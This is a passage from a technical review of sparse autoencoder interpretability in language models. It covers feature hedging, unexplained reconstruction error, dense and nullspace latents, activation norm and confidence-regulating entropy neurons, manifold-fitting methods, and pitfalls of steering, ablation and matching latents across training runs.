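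If the latent has direction (1, 0), it fails to reconstruct feature 2 on 10% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.10. The direction (0.96, 0.29) reduces the error to 0.07. It reconstructs feature 1 slightly worse when that feature is alone, but partly reconstructs both features when they occur together. Training therefore tends to produce a latent that matches neither feature exactly. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent's direction instead has a negative component along the second feature.

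Chanin and colleagues looked for this in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. Old latents did shift more along these directions than along random ones. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536.

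Making an SAE wider therefore reduces this kind of mixing, known as hedging, but it can worsen feature absorption. For example, a latent for American cities might stop firing on New York because a more specific latent fires instead. Absorption is caused by the pressure towards sparsity, whereas hedging results from training the SAE to reduce reconstruction error.

An SAE with enough latents can still merge features if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built data from 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE that also used 11 latents on average recovered the features exactly. With only 5, every latent was a mixture of features. This SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions and the same limit had 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against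 sparsity, and on such a plot the wrong dictionary would have looked better than the correct one.

The problem is also hard to undo. SAEs that began with too few active latents kept many wrong directions even after the researchers raised the number, while those that began with too many recovered once the researchers lowered it to 11. SAEs that ended training with too many active latents also learned mixtures, though many of their latents were still correct.

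The right number of active latents is unknown for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, since latents that contain parts of the same features should have more similar directions. In SAEs of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply once the number of active latents fell below about 200. SAEs near that point also did best on tests of whether a few latents can identify a concept. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100. The method is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one, because the similarity hardly changes over a wide range.

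Merging correlated features could make an SAE's latents look context-dependent. A latent that contains parts of several such features may respond to one of them in a legal text and to another in a news report. It could then look like a slot that the model fills with the current topic, even though every feature in the model has a fixed meaning.

### What SAEs leave out

If activations contained only sparse features, a large enough SAE with the right settings should leave little error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error, x − x̂, in SAEs of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and found it surprisingly predictable. Linear functions of x explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and usually 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller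 ones.

If the missing features were spread evenly across all directions, the best linear prediction of the SAE's error would be a scaled-down copy of the activation x. The actual predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with x, so the error must be concentrated in particular directions. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces, and suggest adding a small dense channel alongside the sparse latents.

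By contrast, the rest of the error, which a linear function of x can't predict, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of Gemma 2 as SAEs grew wider with the same number of active latents. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. This suggests that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that a larger SAE could learn, although the differences are small.

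Interference in the encoder is one possible source of this error, because an ordinary SAE computes all its latents at once. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search that adds latents step by step and accounts for those already chosen, which should correct many errors due to overlap. The search reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged, so encoder interference is probably not the main source of that part. However, the search used the original decoder directions, so it couldn't repair any that were already mixtures. Curved manifolds could also leave an error of this kind.

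### Can interference explain dense latents?

Random interference is a poor explanation for the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B. It is about equally strong in every direction, so it would not lead different SAEs to learn the same dense subspace. Yet SAEs trained from different random seeds learn much the same subspace, as do separately trained SAEs for layers 10 to 22. In Sun and colleagues' retraining experiment, removing that subspace also removed nearly all the dense latents.

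Reconstructing the noise would also reduce an SAE's error very little. With 100 active features of strength 1 in 2,304 dimensions, the average squared projection onto a random direction is only 0.04, whereas a latent for a missing feature reduces the squared error by about 1 whenever that feature is active. An SAE with a limited number of active latents should therefore use them for missing features before noise.

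The known functions of dense latents are also evidence that they are not random mixtures of features. A random mixture would be very unlikely to have 99 tokens that start with T among the 100 it promotes most, or to track the distance from the last period.

Interference from correlated features is harder to rule out. Suppose hundreds of rare legal concepts have directions that each overlap by 0.1 with one shared direction. If 20 of them are active on a token, each with an activation of 1, their contributions along the shared direction add up to 2. This sum would be high throughout legal texts, and SAEs trained with different seeds would find the direction again because it comes from correlations in the data. Deleting the shared direction would also delete the dense latent, so the retraining experiment can't exclude this case. But the direction would then contain information about whether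 a text is legal, and if later layers use that information, we might as well call the direction a dense feature.

Another possibility is that the SAE merges features, especially in the dense latents that Sun and colleagues could not explain. Their retraining experiment gave the same result at two dictionary sizes, but an SAE can merge features at either size if its limit on active latents is too low.

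## Information in activation norm and angle

Interference distorts the readout of one feature by adding parts of other features to it. The length, or norm, of the activation vector can change every readout at once, because a transformer rescales the whole vector before passing it to each layer. Some researchers have therefore proposed that models use the norm as a signal.

Any vector is the product of its length, or norm, and a direction:

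x = ‖x‖u

An activation vector x can be written as ‖x‖u, where ‖x‖ is its length and u is a vector of length 1 that gives its direction. If activations are sparse sums of features, the length just reflects which features are active and how strongly. To show that length is itself a signal, we need evidence that the model adjusts it to serve a function.

### What RMSNorm removes

For a vector with d entries, the RMSNorm step in Llama, Gemma and many other models computes

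RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)/d)

where g is a list of learned weights and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The denominator equals ‖x‖/√d, so if every weight in g is 1, the result always has length √d. GPT-2 and the Pythia models use LayerNorm instead, which first subtracts the average of the entries but removes the length in the same way.

The table shows this for a vector with three entries. The first two hold a feature with its own plane, like the weekday circle, and the third holds an ordinary feature.

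| Change | Vector | Length | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4, 12) | 13 | (0.40, 0.53, 1.60) |
| Double the whole vector | (6, 8, 24) | 26 | (0.40, 0.53, 1.60) |
| Double the part in the plane | (6, 8, 12) | 15.6 | (0.67, 0.89, 1.33) |
| Rotate within the plane | (5, 0, 12) | 13 | (0.67, 0, 1.60) |

RMSNorm removes only the vector's total length, so doubling the whole vector makes no difference to the next layer, and it is puzzling that total length could hold information. Doubling only the part in the plane strengthens that feature and lowers the third entry's normalized value from 1.60 to 1.33, even though the entry itself is still 12. Rotating within the plane changes the feature's value, such as which day it is, without changing any length. In papers, "norm" or "magnitude" may mean the total length or the size of one feature's coefficients.

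Total length still affects how much later layers can turn a vector, because each layer adds its output to the original vector, not to the rescaled copy. The same output therefore turns a longer vector less. If a layer adds a perpendicular output of length 5 to a vector of length 10, the vector turns by 26.6 degrees. If the vector has length 20, it turns by only 14.0 degrees.

### Lowering confidence through an ignored direction

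After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose W turns some directions into almost nothing. We can then split the vector into a part r that W reads and a perpendicular part n that it ignores:

logits = √d · Wr / √(‖r‖² + ‖n‖²)

The ignored part appears only in the denominator. If n is as long as r, it divides all the logits by √2.

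If two candidate tokens have logits that differ by 4 when n is zero, the likelier token has probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.982. When the ignored part is as long as the rest, the difference falls to 4/√2 = 2.83 and the probability to 0.944. The last column gives the entropy, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. For two tokens, it ranges from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even split).

| Length of n relative to r | Logit gap | Top probability | Entropy |
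|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.982 | 0.13 bits |
| 1 | 2.83 | 0.944 | 0.31 bits |
| 2 | 1.79 | 0.857 | 0.59 bits |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.780 | 0.76 bits |

The first token stays ahead however long n is, so the model can become less confident without changing its answer, which helps when it would otherwise be overconfident. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Moving from the first row to the second raises this loss by 0.04 if the first token is correct and lowers it by 1.13 if the second is. The change therefore lowers the average loss if the first token is wrong more than about 3.4% of the time.

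Strictly speaking, the signal here is the amount of n relative to r, not the total length, since doubling both would leave the logits unchanged. The model can store this signal along an ordinary direction, and an SAE can learn that direction. The signal's effect is unusual because it rescales all the logits instead of adding to some of them.

### Entropy neurons

The first evidence that models do this came from some unusual neurons in the last layer of GPT-2. Their output weights were very large but, when multiplied by the unembedding matrix, had almost no effect on any particular token. Training penalizes large weights, so the neurons presumably did something useful. Wes Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons because increasing their activation changed the entropy of the output more than increasing the activation of other neurons did.

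*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains the mechanism using a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix, which finds perpendicular directions in the residual stream and ranks them by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. GPT-2 small has 768 such directions, and the amplification drops to nearly zero at around the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the dozen or so directions after that point. These weakly amplified directions are surprising because the matrix maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 tokens and could easily have used every dimension.

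To test whether the neurons work through normalization, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average. They measured the change in loss once with the final LayerNorm's denominator recomputed (the total effect) and once with it held at its original value (the direct effect). The two effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. Stolfo and colleagues also found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B, so the mechanism occurs with both LayerNorm and RMSNorm.

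One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents very large losses when the model assigns high probability to a wrong token. In one text, the model wrongly assigned high probability to "Mes" continuing as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

The same neuron is active in repeated text. When a passage occurs twice, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier copy and predict that the same token will come next, which makes the model very confident. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and, during the second copy, stopped the neuron from rising above its average in the first copy. The output entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. Disabling three induction heads returned the neuron's activation nearly to its first-copy level,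 which suggests that it responds to a signal from these heads.

A model can also adjust its confidence without using the norm. Stolfo and colleagues found other neurons that raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is, which moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies. These neurons act through an ordinary direction that the unembedding matrix maps to logits. A latent that correlates with entropy could therefore belong to either mechanism, and freezing the normalization would distinguish them.

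### Attention sinks and very long vectors

Models also use the ignored directions for attention sinks, which are unrelated to confidence. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found this by studying the 5% of directions that LLaMA 2's unembedding matrix amplifies least, which he named the "dark" subspace. Attention sinks were the main use of this subspace, although Cancedda had expected models to keep long-range information there, where it would not disturb the next prediction.

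An attention head spreads a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even when none of them holds useful information. Heads often put the attention they don't need on the first token, which is the same start-of-text marker in every input. In LLaMA 2 13B, an early layer adds a very long vector at this token, almost all of it in the dark subspace, and the vector remains until the last few layers. Heads can safely attend to the first token because what they copy from it hardly affects the prediction.

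Removing the dark part of every token's vector in the early and middle layers greatly worsened the model's predictions. Cancedda then swapped these parts between different texts. This left the first token's vector unchanged, since it doesn't depend on the text, and the dark subspace no longer had any special importance. Removing the dark part from the first token alone worsened the predictions again. Cancedda concludes that the subspace mainly serves to make attention sinks possible.

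This doesn't rule out confidence regulation in the same directions. Swapping dark parts between texts leaves their typical length about the same, so the logits would still be divided by a similar amount on average. The model would lose only the token-by-token adjustment, which may have little effect on the average loss.

Attention sinks can also distort measurements of vector length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports the standard deviation of vector lengths as a percentage of their mean. At three-quarters of the depth of Qwen2.5 7B, it was 7% across the last tokens of different prompts but 479% across all prompt tokens. A few extreme vectors can produce such a figure. If one vector in 100 is 100 times as long as the others, the percentage is about 495%. A correlation between length and some property of the text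 could therefore depend almost entirely on whether the analysis includes the first token.

### Nullspace latents

Sun and colleagues looked for these signals among the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B. They took the ten directions that the model's unembedding matrix amplifies least, which are roughly its nullspace, and measured how much of each latent's encoder direction lies within them. At layer 25, this share was below 0.2 for 99.6% of latents. Three-quarters of the remaining 0.4% were dense, and these made up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

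That makes nullspace latents the largest group that Sun and colleagues identified at layer 25, about twice the size of the group for first letters. But 0.2 is a low threshold, because a direction with a fifth of its length in a subspace has only 4% of its squared length there.

The latents are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them. The tokens they promote most are typically ones that rarely appeared in the training data. We would expect this from directions that barely affect the output of the unembedding matrix, since the ranking of tokens then depends on tiny differences.

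Sun and colleagues therefore tested how nullspace latents affect the output. They chose latents with a share above 0.3, removed the information along each one's decoder direction, and compared the change in entropy with that for 50 random latents. Some nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than the random ones. One that stood out belongs to an antipodal pair whose combined activation correlates strongly with the output's entropy. Removing the pair's direction made the model more confident, but the effect was much smaller when they froze the RMSNorm denominator.

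The evidence for this pair is strong because the intervention changed the entropy in the expected direction, and freezing the denominator removed most of the effect. A role in regulating confidence would also explain why the latents are dense, since the model makes a prediction with some degree of confidence at every token.

The evidence doesn't cover the whole 40%, since removing some nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these latents track attention sinks instead, but that doesn't obviously explain why they are dense. In LLaMA 2 13B, Cancedda found that tokens other than the first that consistently attract a lot of attention made up only about 3% of the cases examined. A latent that marked such tokens would be sparse, though its antipodal partner could be active on all the others.

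### Changing length and angle separately

Two studies from 2026 compare length and direction more generally, and at first they seem to disagree about how much length matters. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, disturbed the activations of Pythia-410M. They either stretched or shrank each vector, or rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. To make the comparison fair, they moved the end of the vector by the same distance δ in both cases:

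δ = |1 − α| · ‖x‖ for scaling by α

δ = ‖x‖ · √(2(1 − cos θ)) for rotation by θ

For a vector of length 20, a displacement of 5 means scaling by 0.75 or 1.25, or rotating by 14.4 degrees. Vardhan and Teja applied these changes to every token at layers 8 to 15. They measured the loss on ordinary text and the accuracy on 200 sentence pairs that test subject-verb agreement, such as "the dogs run" versus "the dogs runs". Without these changes, the loss was 4.11 and the accuracy was 89.5%.

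| Displacement | Added loss, scaling | Added loss, rotation | Accuracy, scaling | Accuracy, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.60 | 7.72 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

Rotating an activation raises the loss more than scaling it does, especially when the change is small. At a displacement of 1, rotation adds 42.9 times as much loss. But scaling causes more agreement errors. Vardhan and Teja infer that direction and length have partly distinct roles, and that length matters more for syntax.

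The result for loss is roughly what we would expect from normalization. LayerNorm removes a uniform change of scale before the next layer processes the vector, so scaling affects the loss only by changing the relative weight of later layers' outputs. A random rotation changes the next layer's input immediately. The factor of 42.9 is also the extreme case, and it falls to 1.4 at a displacement of 20. Rotations grow about three times as much as changes of scale through the network, so the two disturbances are no longer the same size by the end.

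The agreement result is harder to explain. A rotation with displacement 5 almost doubles the loss but lowers accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. Each test compares two nearly identical sentences, so damage that affects both equally may cancel out. Vardhan and Teja also chose at random whether to stretch or shrink activations. If the activations for one sentence in a pair were stretched and those for the other were shrunk, the comparison could partly reflect that difference rather than grammar.

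They propose that length encodes how deep a word is in the sentence's grammatical structure. They report a correlation of 0.142 between the two, which is highly statistically significant but means that length accounts for only about 2% of the variation in depth. An earlier paper, *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019), had found that a vector's length after a learned projection encodes depth. This is the length of only one part of the vector. It survives normalization, so it is a more plausible place to encode depth than the total length.

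OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, showed the same pattern for loss, but in TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, scaling did about five times as much damage as rotation at a small displacement. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization explains the difference, but both types cancel a uniform change of scale. The displacements may also not have been comparable. A displacement of 2 is about a tenth of a typical vector's length in Pythia-410M, but it would be a much larger share in a model with shorter activation vectors.

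Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether the length of an activation vector contains information about concepts. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets that cover truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. For each pair of model and dataset, they trained one linear probe on the activation vector, one on the same vector rescaled to length 1, and one on the length alone.

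Rescaling changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on short film reviews, for example, the probe scored 92.5% on the original vectors and 92.4% on the rescaled ones. Probes on length alone scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance. This was true even for Gemma 2 9B, whose vector lengths vary far more from prompt to prompt than those of the other models.

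Aparin and Gaintseva then steered the models by turning each vector towards a concept direction s until the cosine similarity reached a target γ, and afterwards multiplying the length by β:

y = β‖x‖(γs + √(1 − γ²)v)

Here v is the direction of the component of x perpendicular to s. Changing β does not change the angle. They measured damage to the model by its perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts ordinary text less well. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of its normal value.

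| Target γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

Increasing the length makes strong steering less harmful, while steering success changes by at most 2.5 percentage points across the tested values of β. The benefit is large only where the model is already badly damaged, and length has little effect at γ = 0.3.

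Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more capacity for information other than the steered concept. It's unclear how this would work, since the next layer normalizes the vector and so gets the same input for every β. The difference must come from the relative weight of the later layers' outputs when they are added to the vector. Those outputs are computed from a distorted input and have less weight when the vector is longer, which might be enough to explain the lower perplexity.

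The two studies are compatible. The probes test whether a label can be recovered from length, while the perturbations test what happens when length changes, and changing length can do damage even if no label can be recovered from it. Where both studies used probes, they agree. Vardhan and Teja predicted a word's part of speech with 81.6% accuracy from direction alone, 82.3% from the whole vector and 29.7% from length. Guessing would give 16.7%, so length contains a little information about part of speech, but far less than direction does.

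Neither study tests the confidence mechanism. Truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment are properties we would expect to have directions. A probe for the entropy of the model's next prediction would be more relevant, especially one that compared the total length with the length of the part in the nullspace.

### Storing a sequence by scale

The clearest case of information stored in magnitude comes from small recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read a sequence of tokens and then repeat it. Unlike a transformer, a recurrent network must hold the whole sequence in one state vector. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude instead of in different directions.

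Suppose token A has the direction (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1), and the network multiplies the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

and A, A, B becomes (1.1, 0.01). To decode the first vector, we take the larger coordinate, which gives A, and subtract (1, 0). This leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the second token is B, and subtracting again leaves A.

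No linear readout can find the second token directly. The two coordinates always add up to 1.11, so the first determines the other. The first coordinate is 0.10, 0.11, 1.10 or 1.11 when the second token is A, and 0, 0.01, 1.00 or 1.01 when it is B. In increasing order, these values alternate between B and A in pairs, so no single threshold separates them. The positions also share the same two directions, so no subspace belongs to the second token alone.

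Csordás and colleagues tested this account by learning a scaling factor for each position and using it to predict and replace individual tokens. They found only the scale-based code in the smallest networks, while larger networks had linear representations. The scale-based code is a counterexample to the claim that networks always store features as directions, but it seems to depend on a shortage of dimensions.

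RMSNorm wouldn't destroy such a code, because it keeps the ratios between the parts of a vector. Interference would be a bigger problem, since noise near the 0.21 calculated earlier for Gemma 2 2B would hide a component of size 0.01. The code is also less necessary in transformers, because they keep a separate vector for each token.

### Distance and angle between words

Length and angle are used differently for syntax, where they describe the difference between two tokens' vectors. Hewitt and Manning found a projection in which words that are close in a sentence's grammatical structure lie close together. The distance between two words in this projection shows whether a grammatical relation links them, but not which one.

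Diego-Simón, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2024), in *A Polar Coordinate System Represents Syntax in Large Language Models*, proposed that the angle supplies the rest. Their probe projects the vectors of two words and subtracts one from the other:

p = P(xᵢ − xⱼ)

The length of p indicates whether two words are related, and its direction indicates how. In "the dog chased the cat", "dog" and "cat" should both lie close to "chased", but in different directions from it, because one is the subject and the other is the object. Reversing the subtraction reverses p, so its direction can also show which word depends on which. The probe recovered both the type and the direction of relations and performed nearly twice as well as the earlier distance-based probe. The code appeared in a low-dimensional subspace in the middle layers of many models.

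This polar code is compatible with features being directions, because "subject of" corresponds to a fixed offset between two vectors. But, as with binding tags, the relation between the two tokens would be hard to see with an SAE. The probe's success also does not show whether the model uses the distance. Attention heads compare vectors with dot products, which track distance only if the projected vectors have similar lengths. A more direct test would be to change the offset between a noun and a verb from subject to object and check whether the model treats the noun as the object.

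## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Most of the evidence that researchers notice first, such as a latent that fires on many tokens or has a vague label, fits several of the five explanations. Choosing between them requires experiments for which they predict different results. In the table, T marks a prediction that at least one experiment has tested, though often in a single model or on artificial data. The letter I marks a prediction inferred from how the mechanism works.

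| | Curved manifold | Joint code | Binding | Interference | Norm signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Depends on the feature and on how finely latents tile it (T) | High for each part (T) | High only for slots filled on most tokens (I) | Low for the feature, high for a latent with a low threshold (I) | High, since every prediction has some degree of confidence (T) |
| Dimension | Two or more, inseparable (T) | Several, separable (T) | A few, shared by many entities (T) | One per feature (T) | One or a few that the output matrix almost ignores (T) |
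| Co-activation of latents | Axes fire together, tiles exclude each other (I) | Latents for different parts fire together (I) | One latent fires on everything with the same tag (I) | Latents mix features that occur together (T) | Unrelated to topic (I) |
| New training seed | Same shape, different latents (I) | Same subspace, perhaps rotated axes (I) | Same subspace (I) | Random mixtures change, mixtures of correlated features return (I) | Same direction (I) |
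| Wider dictionary | Finer tiles, unless the feature's strength varies (T) | Combinations replace parts (T) | The slot may split by topic (I) | Less hedging, more absorption (T) | Little change (I) |
| New context | Position follows the value, but the shape can change (T) | One part changes, the others stay (T) | The same direction refers to something else (T) | The readout shifts with other active features (T) | Follows the model's uncertainty (T) |
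| Rescaling the vector | No effect on the next layer's input (I) | No effect on the next layer's input (I) | No effect on the next layer's input (I) | No effect on the next layer's input (I) | No effect, but changing the ignored part alone changes confidence (T) |

Changing one component of the vector while holding the RMSNorm denominator fixed is more informative than measuring density or rescaling the whole vector. Density is a poor test because every explanation allows dense latents, and rescaling is no better because normalization cancels the change.

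All the predictions about new seeds are inferences. Researchers have found that dense latents keep their subspace across seeds while the individual latents change, but they didn't know which mechanism produced those latents.

### Curves, probes, steering and ablation

Principal component analysis (PCA) can show a curve even if a model has only ordinary one-dimensional features. Suppose a model stores temperature as three on-off features, "above 0 degrees", "above 10 degrees" and "above 20 degrees". Four temperatures from cold to hot then have the codes 000, 100, 110 and 111. Neighbouring codes are 1 apart, so the first and last would be 3 apart if the codes lay on a straight line. They are only √3 (about 1.73) apart because each step is at right angles to the others. A plot of the first two principal components shows an arch, with the coldest and hottest temperatures at one height and the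 two middle ones at another.

An intervention could show which description fits the model. Switching off only "above 10 degrees" in the code 111 gives 101, which lies off the arch. If later layers still respond sensibly to the other two features, the model probably uses three separate features. If the output makes sense only for points on the arch, the model probably treats temperature as one quantity.

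PCA can also miss a shape that lies outside the directions of most variation, and it doesn't measure how well a circle fits. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, address both problems. Their method, SMDS, starts from labelled examples and a proposed shape. If dates lie on a circle and δ is the fraction of a year between two of them, the distance between their points should be

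d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

This is 2 for dates half a year apart and close to 0 for December 31 and January 1. SMDS then finds the linear projection W that minimizes

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)², summed over all pairs i < j

A score called stress measures how far the projected distances are from the ideal ones on held-out examples, where 0 is a perfect match. Researchers can repeat the procedure with lines, semicircles or clusters to see which shape fits best.

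In instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B, a circle fitted dates best, and a sphere fitted the locations of cities better than a plane or a cylinder did. In the Llama model, the stress (lower is better) was 0.10 for the sphere and 0.15 for the plane. Location may therefore be a spherical feature, a kind that earlier studies of manifolds did not report, although the scores for different shapes are often close.

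The shape that best fits the activations also depends on the question. When a model was given the same facts about dates, its activations at the end of the prompt formed a circle if the question was who came first, and separate clusters if it was about the season. So a representation that changes with context is weaker evidence for binding than it may seem.

SMDS can only compare proposed shapes, and only for features whose values can be labeled. The projection could also fit a shape to noise, so Tiblias and colleagues ran a control with randomized labels. For a task that combined dates and durations, the stress in the Llama model rose from 0.11 to 0.63, so the method's flexibility alone does not explain the fit to the real labels.

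A linear probe should be judged only by its accuracy on new examples, because in 2,304 dimensions it can match almost any labels on 1,000 examples exactly. Even if that accuracy is high, the model may not use what the probe finds. For example, GPT-2 represents the months in a circle but can't use that circle to do arithmetic.

To test whether models use the shapes that SMDS finds, Tiblias and colleagues added noise at the date's token in the first layer. The Llama model became less accurate when the noise was in a two-dimensional subspace found by SMDS, but noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore uses something in that plane. But the noise would also disrupt separate directions for winter and summer within the plane, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the circular shape.

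Steering can give false positives because a large enough push along almost any direction changes the output. If a direction's coordinate runs from −3 to 3 on real text, setting it to 12 gives later layers an input unlike any in training, so the result may reveal little about what the direction does at ordinary values. Even a coordinate within its usual range can form an abnormal combination with the others, like the code 101 in the temperature example. It is safer to copy values from real tokens, compare the effect with that of equally large pushes in random directions, and check that the effect grows steadily with the size of the push.

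Ablation can mislead in a different way, by changing the vector's length. Suppose the component we remove before the final RMSNorm makes up 36% of the vector's squared length and is perpendicular to the rest. Normalization then enlarges the rest by 1/√0.64, or 1.25, and the logits that the rest produces grow by the same factor. The model becomes more confident even if the component's size never varied with the model's uncertainty. Freezing the RMSNorm denominator at its original value removes this effect. If an ablation's effect disappears when we freeze the denominator, we know only that the effect came from the change in length. To call the component a confidence regulator, we also have to show that its size changes when the model would otherwise be too confident or too cautious.

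Counting how often latents fire together can mislead too. Bhalla and colleagues point out that latents may fire together because they represent one manifold or because their concepts tend to occur in the same texts. Dense latents also often fire together by chance. Two independent latents that each fire on 40% of tokens would both fire on about 16% of tokens.

### Matching latents across training runs

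To test whether a latent is stable across seeds, we first have to decide when latents from two SAEs count as the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three measures. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the two decoder directions. Activation similarity is

ρ = E[zᵢzⱼ] / √(E[zᵢ²] · E[zⱼ²])

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the latents' activations and E is the average over tokens. Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when we remove each latent's contribution.

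Suvorikova and colleagues prove that these measures can disagree completely. Even with perfect reconstruction, two latents can have the same direction but never fire together, or have perpendicular directions but always fire together. If the later layers were linear, causal similarity would equal ρ times the cosine between the two directions after those layers transformed them.

None of the measures would identify an antipodal pair as one signal. The decoder similarity is −1, and the activation similarity is 0 because the latents never fire together. In the linear case, the causal similarity is therefore also 0. The effective interference that Costa and Tolooshams define is 0 too.

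Comparing single latents also fails when one SAE's axes are rotated relative to another's. If one SAE represents two dense signals along their true axes and another uses axes rotated by 45 degrees, the best match between latents has a cosine of only 0.71, even though the two subspaces are identical. For dense latents, we should therefore compare subspaces as well as individual directions.

Suvorikova and colleagues also matched whole dictionaries. They gave each latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, then distributed this weight among the latents of the other SAE, favouring those with similar activations. One latent can match several others. Two SAEs of a small model trained on children's stories each had a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my". In this pair, 99% of one latent's weight went to the other but made up only 55% of the other's weight, so the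 match was not one-to-one.

The same method was used to measure which latents account for the mismatch between SAEs trained with different seeds. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a third small model, the most active latents had about half the total weight but contributed 16% to 29% of the mismatch. The least active latents had a tenth of the weight but contributed 28% to 40%. Dense latents probably belong mostly to the most active group, which is more stable, though Suvorikova and colleagues did not sort latents by density.

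A latent that SAEs learn from every seed is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but it may not match a feature of the model. The SAEs could be learning the same principal components each time, or the same mixture of correlated features.

### Other ways to extract features

Bilinear autoencoders replace the SAE's weighted sums with products of weighted sums. In Dooms and Gauderis (2025), *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, the basic latent is

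z = (l·x)(r·x)

where l and r are learned lists of weights. The autoencoder reconstructs the products of every two entries in x, instead of x itself. If l and r both equal a direction v, the latent is the square of x's coordinate along v. It has the value 4 whether the coordinate is 2 or −2, so one latent replaces an antipodal pair but loses the sign. It could keep the sign if r were instead a direction along which x is always positive.

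Sums of these latents can cover a manifold. For example, (v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)² is the squared distance from the centre of a plane, so it is the same for every day on a weekday circle. Dooms and Gauderis made the autoencoder combine latents through a narrow bottleneck, then used its weights to find groups and each group's three main directions. They inspected about 50 candidates from layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B. Most of the concepts looked linear, but roughly half showed additional nonlinear structure. About 2% of the latents stayed dense despite a sparsity penalty.

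*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders trained from different seeds were over 99% similar as a whole. This is less striking than it sounds, because the autoencoder is linear in the products and so, like PCA, may strongly favour one subspace. Across autoencoders with different sparsity penalties, individual latents agreed by only 15% to 50%, while the subspace they spanned agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity.

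Bilinear autoencoders can therefore find a multi-dimensional subspace without labels or a shape proposed in advance. They can't show that the model uses that subspace, and both papers leave interventions to future work. The 2025 version also divides every input by its length, so it can't detect a signal carried by that length. Like an SAE, it also can't link two tokens that share a binding tag.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs that use the order of tokens. Training latents to stay steady over neighbouring tokens should help separate a signal for the current topic, which changes slowly, from one for the current word. But a steady latent could be a slot or a fixed property of the passage, so steadiness alone wouldn't settle the question of binding. This training could also miss a signal that changes at every token, such as the model's confidence.

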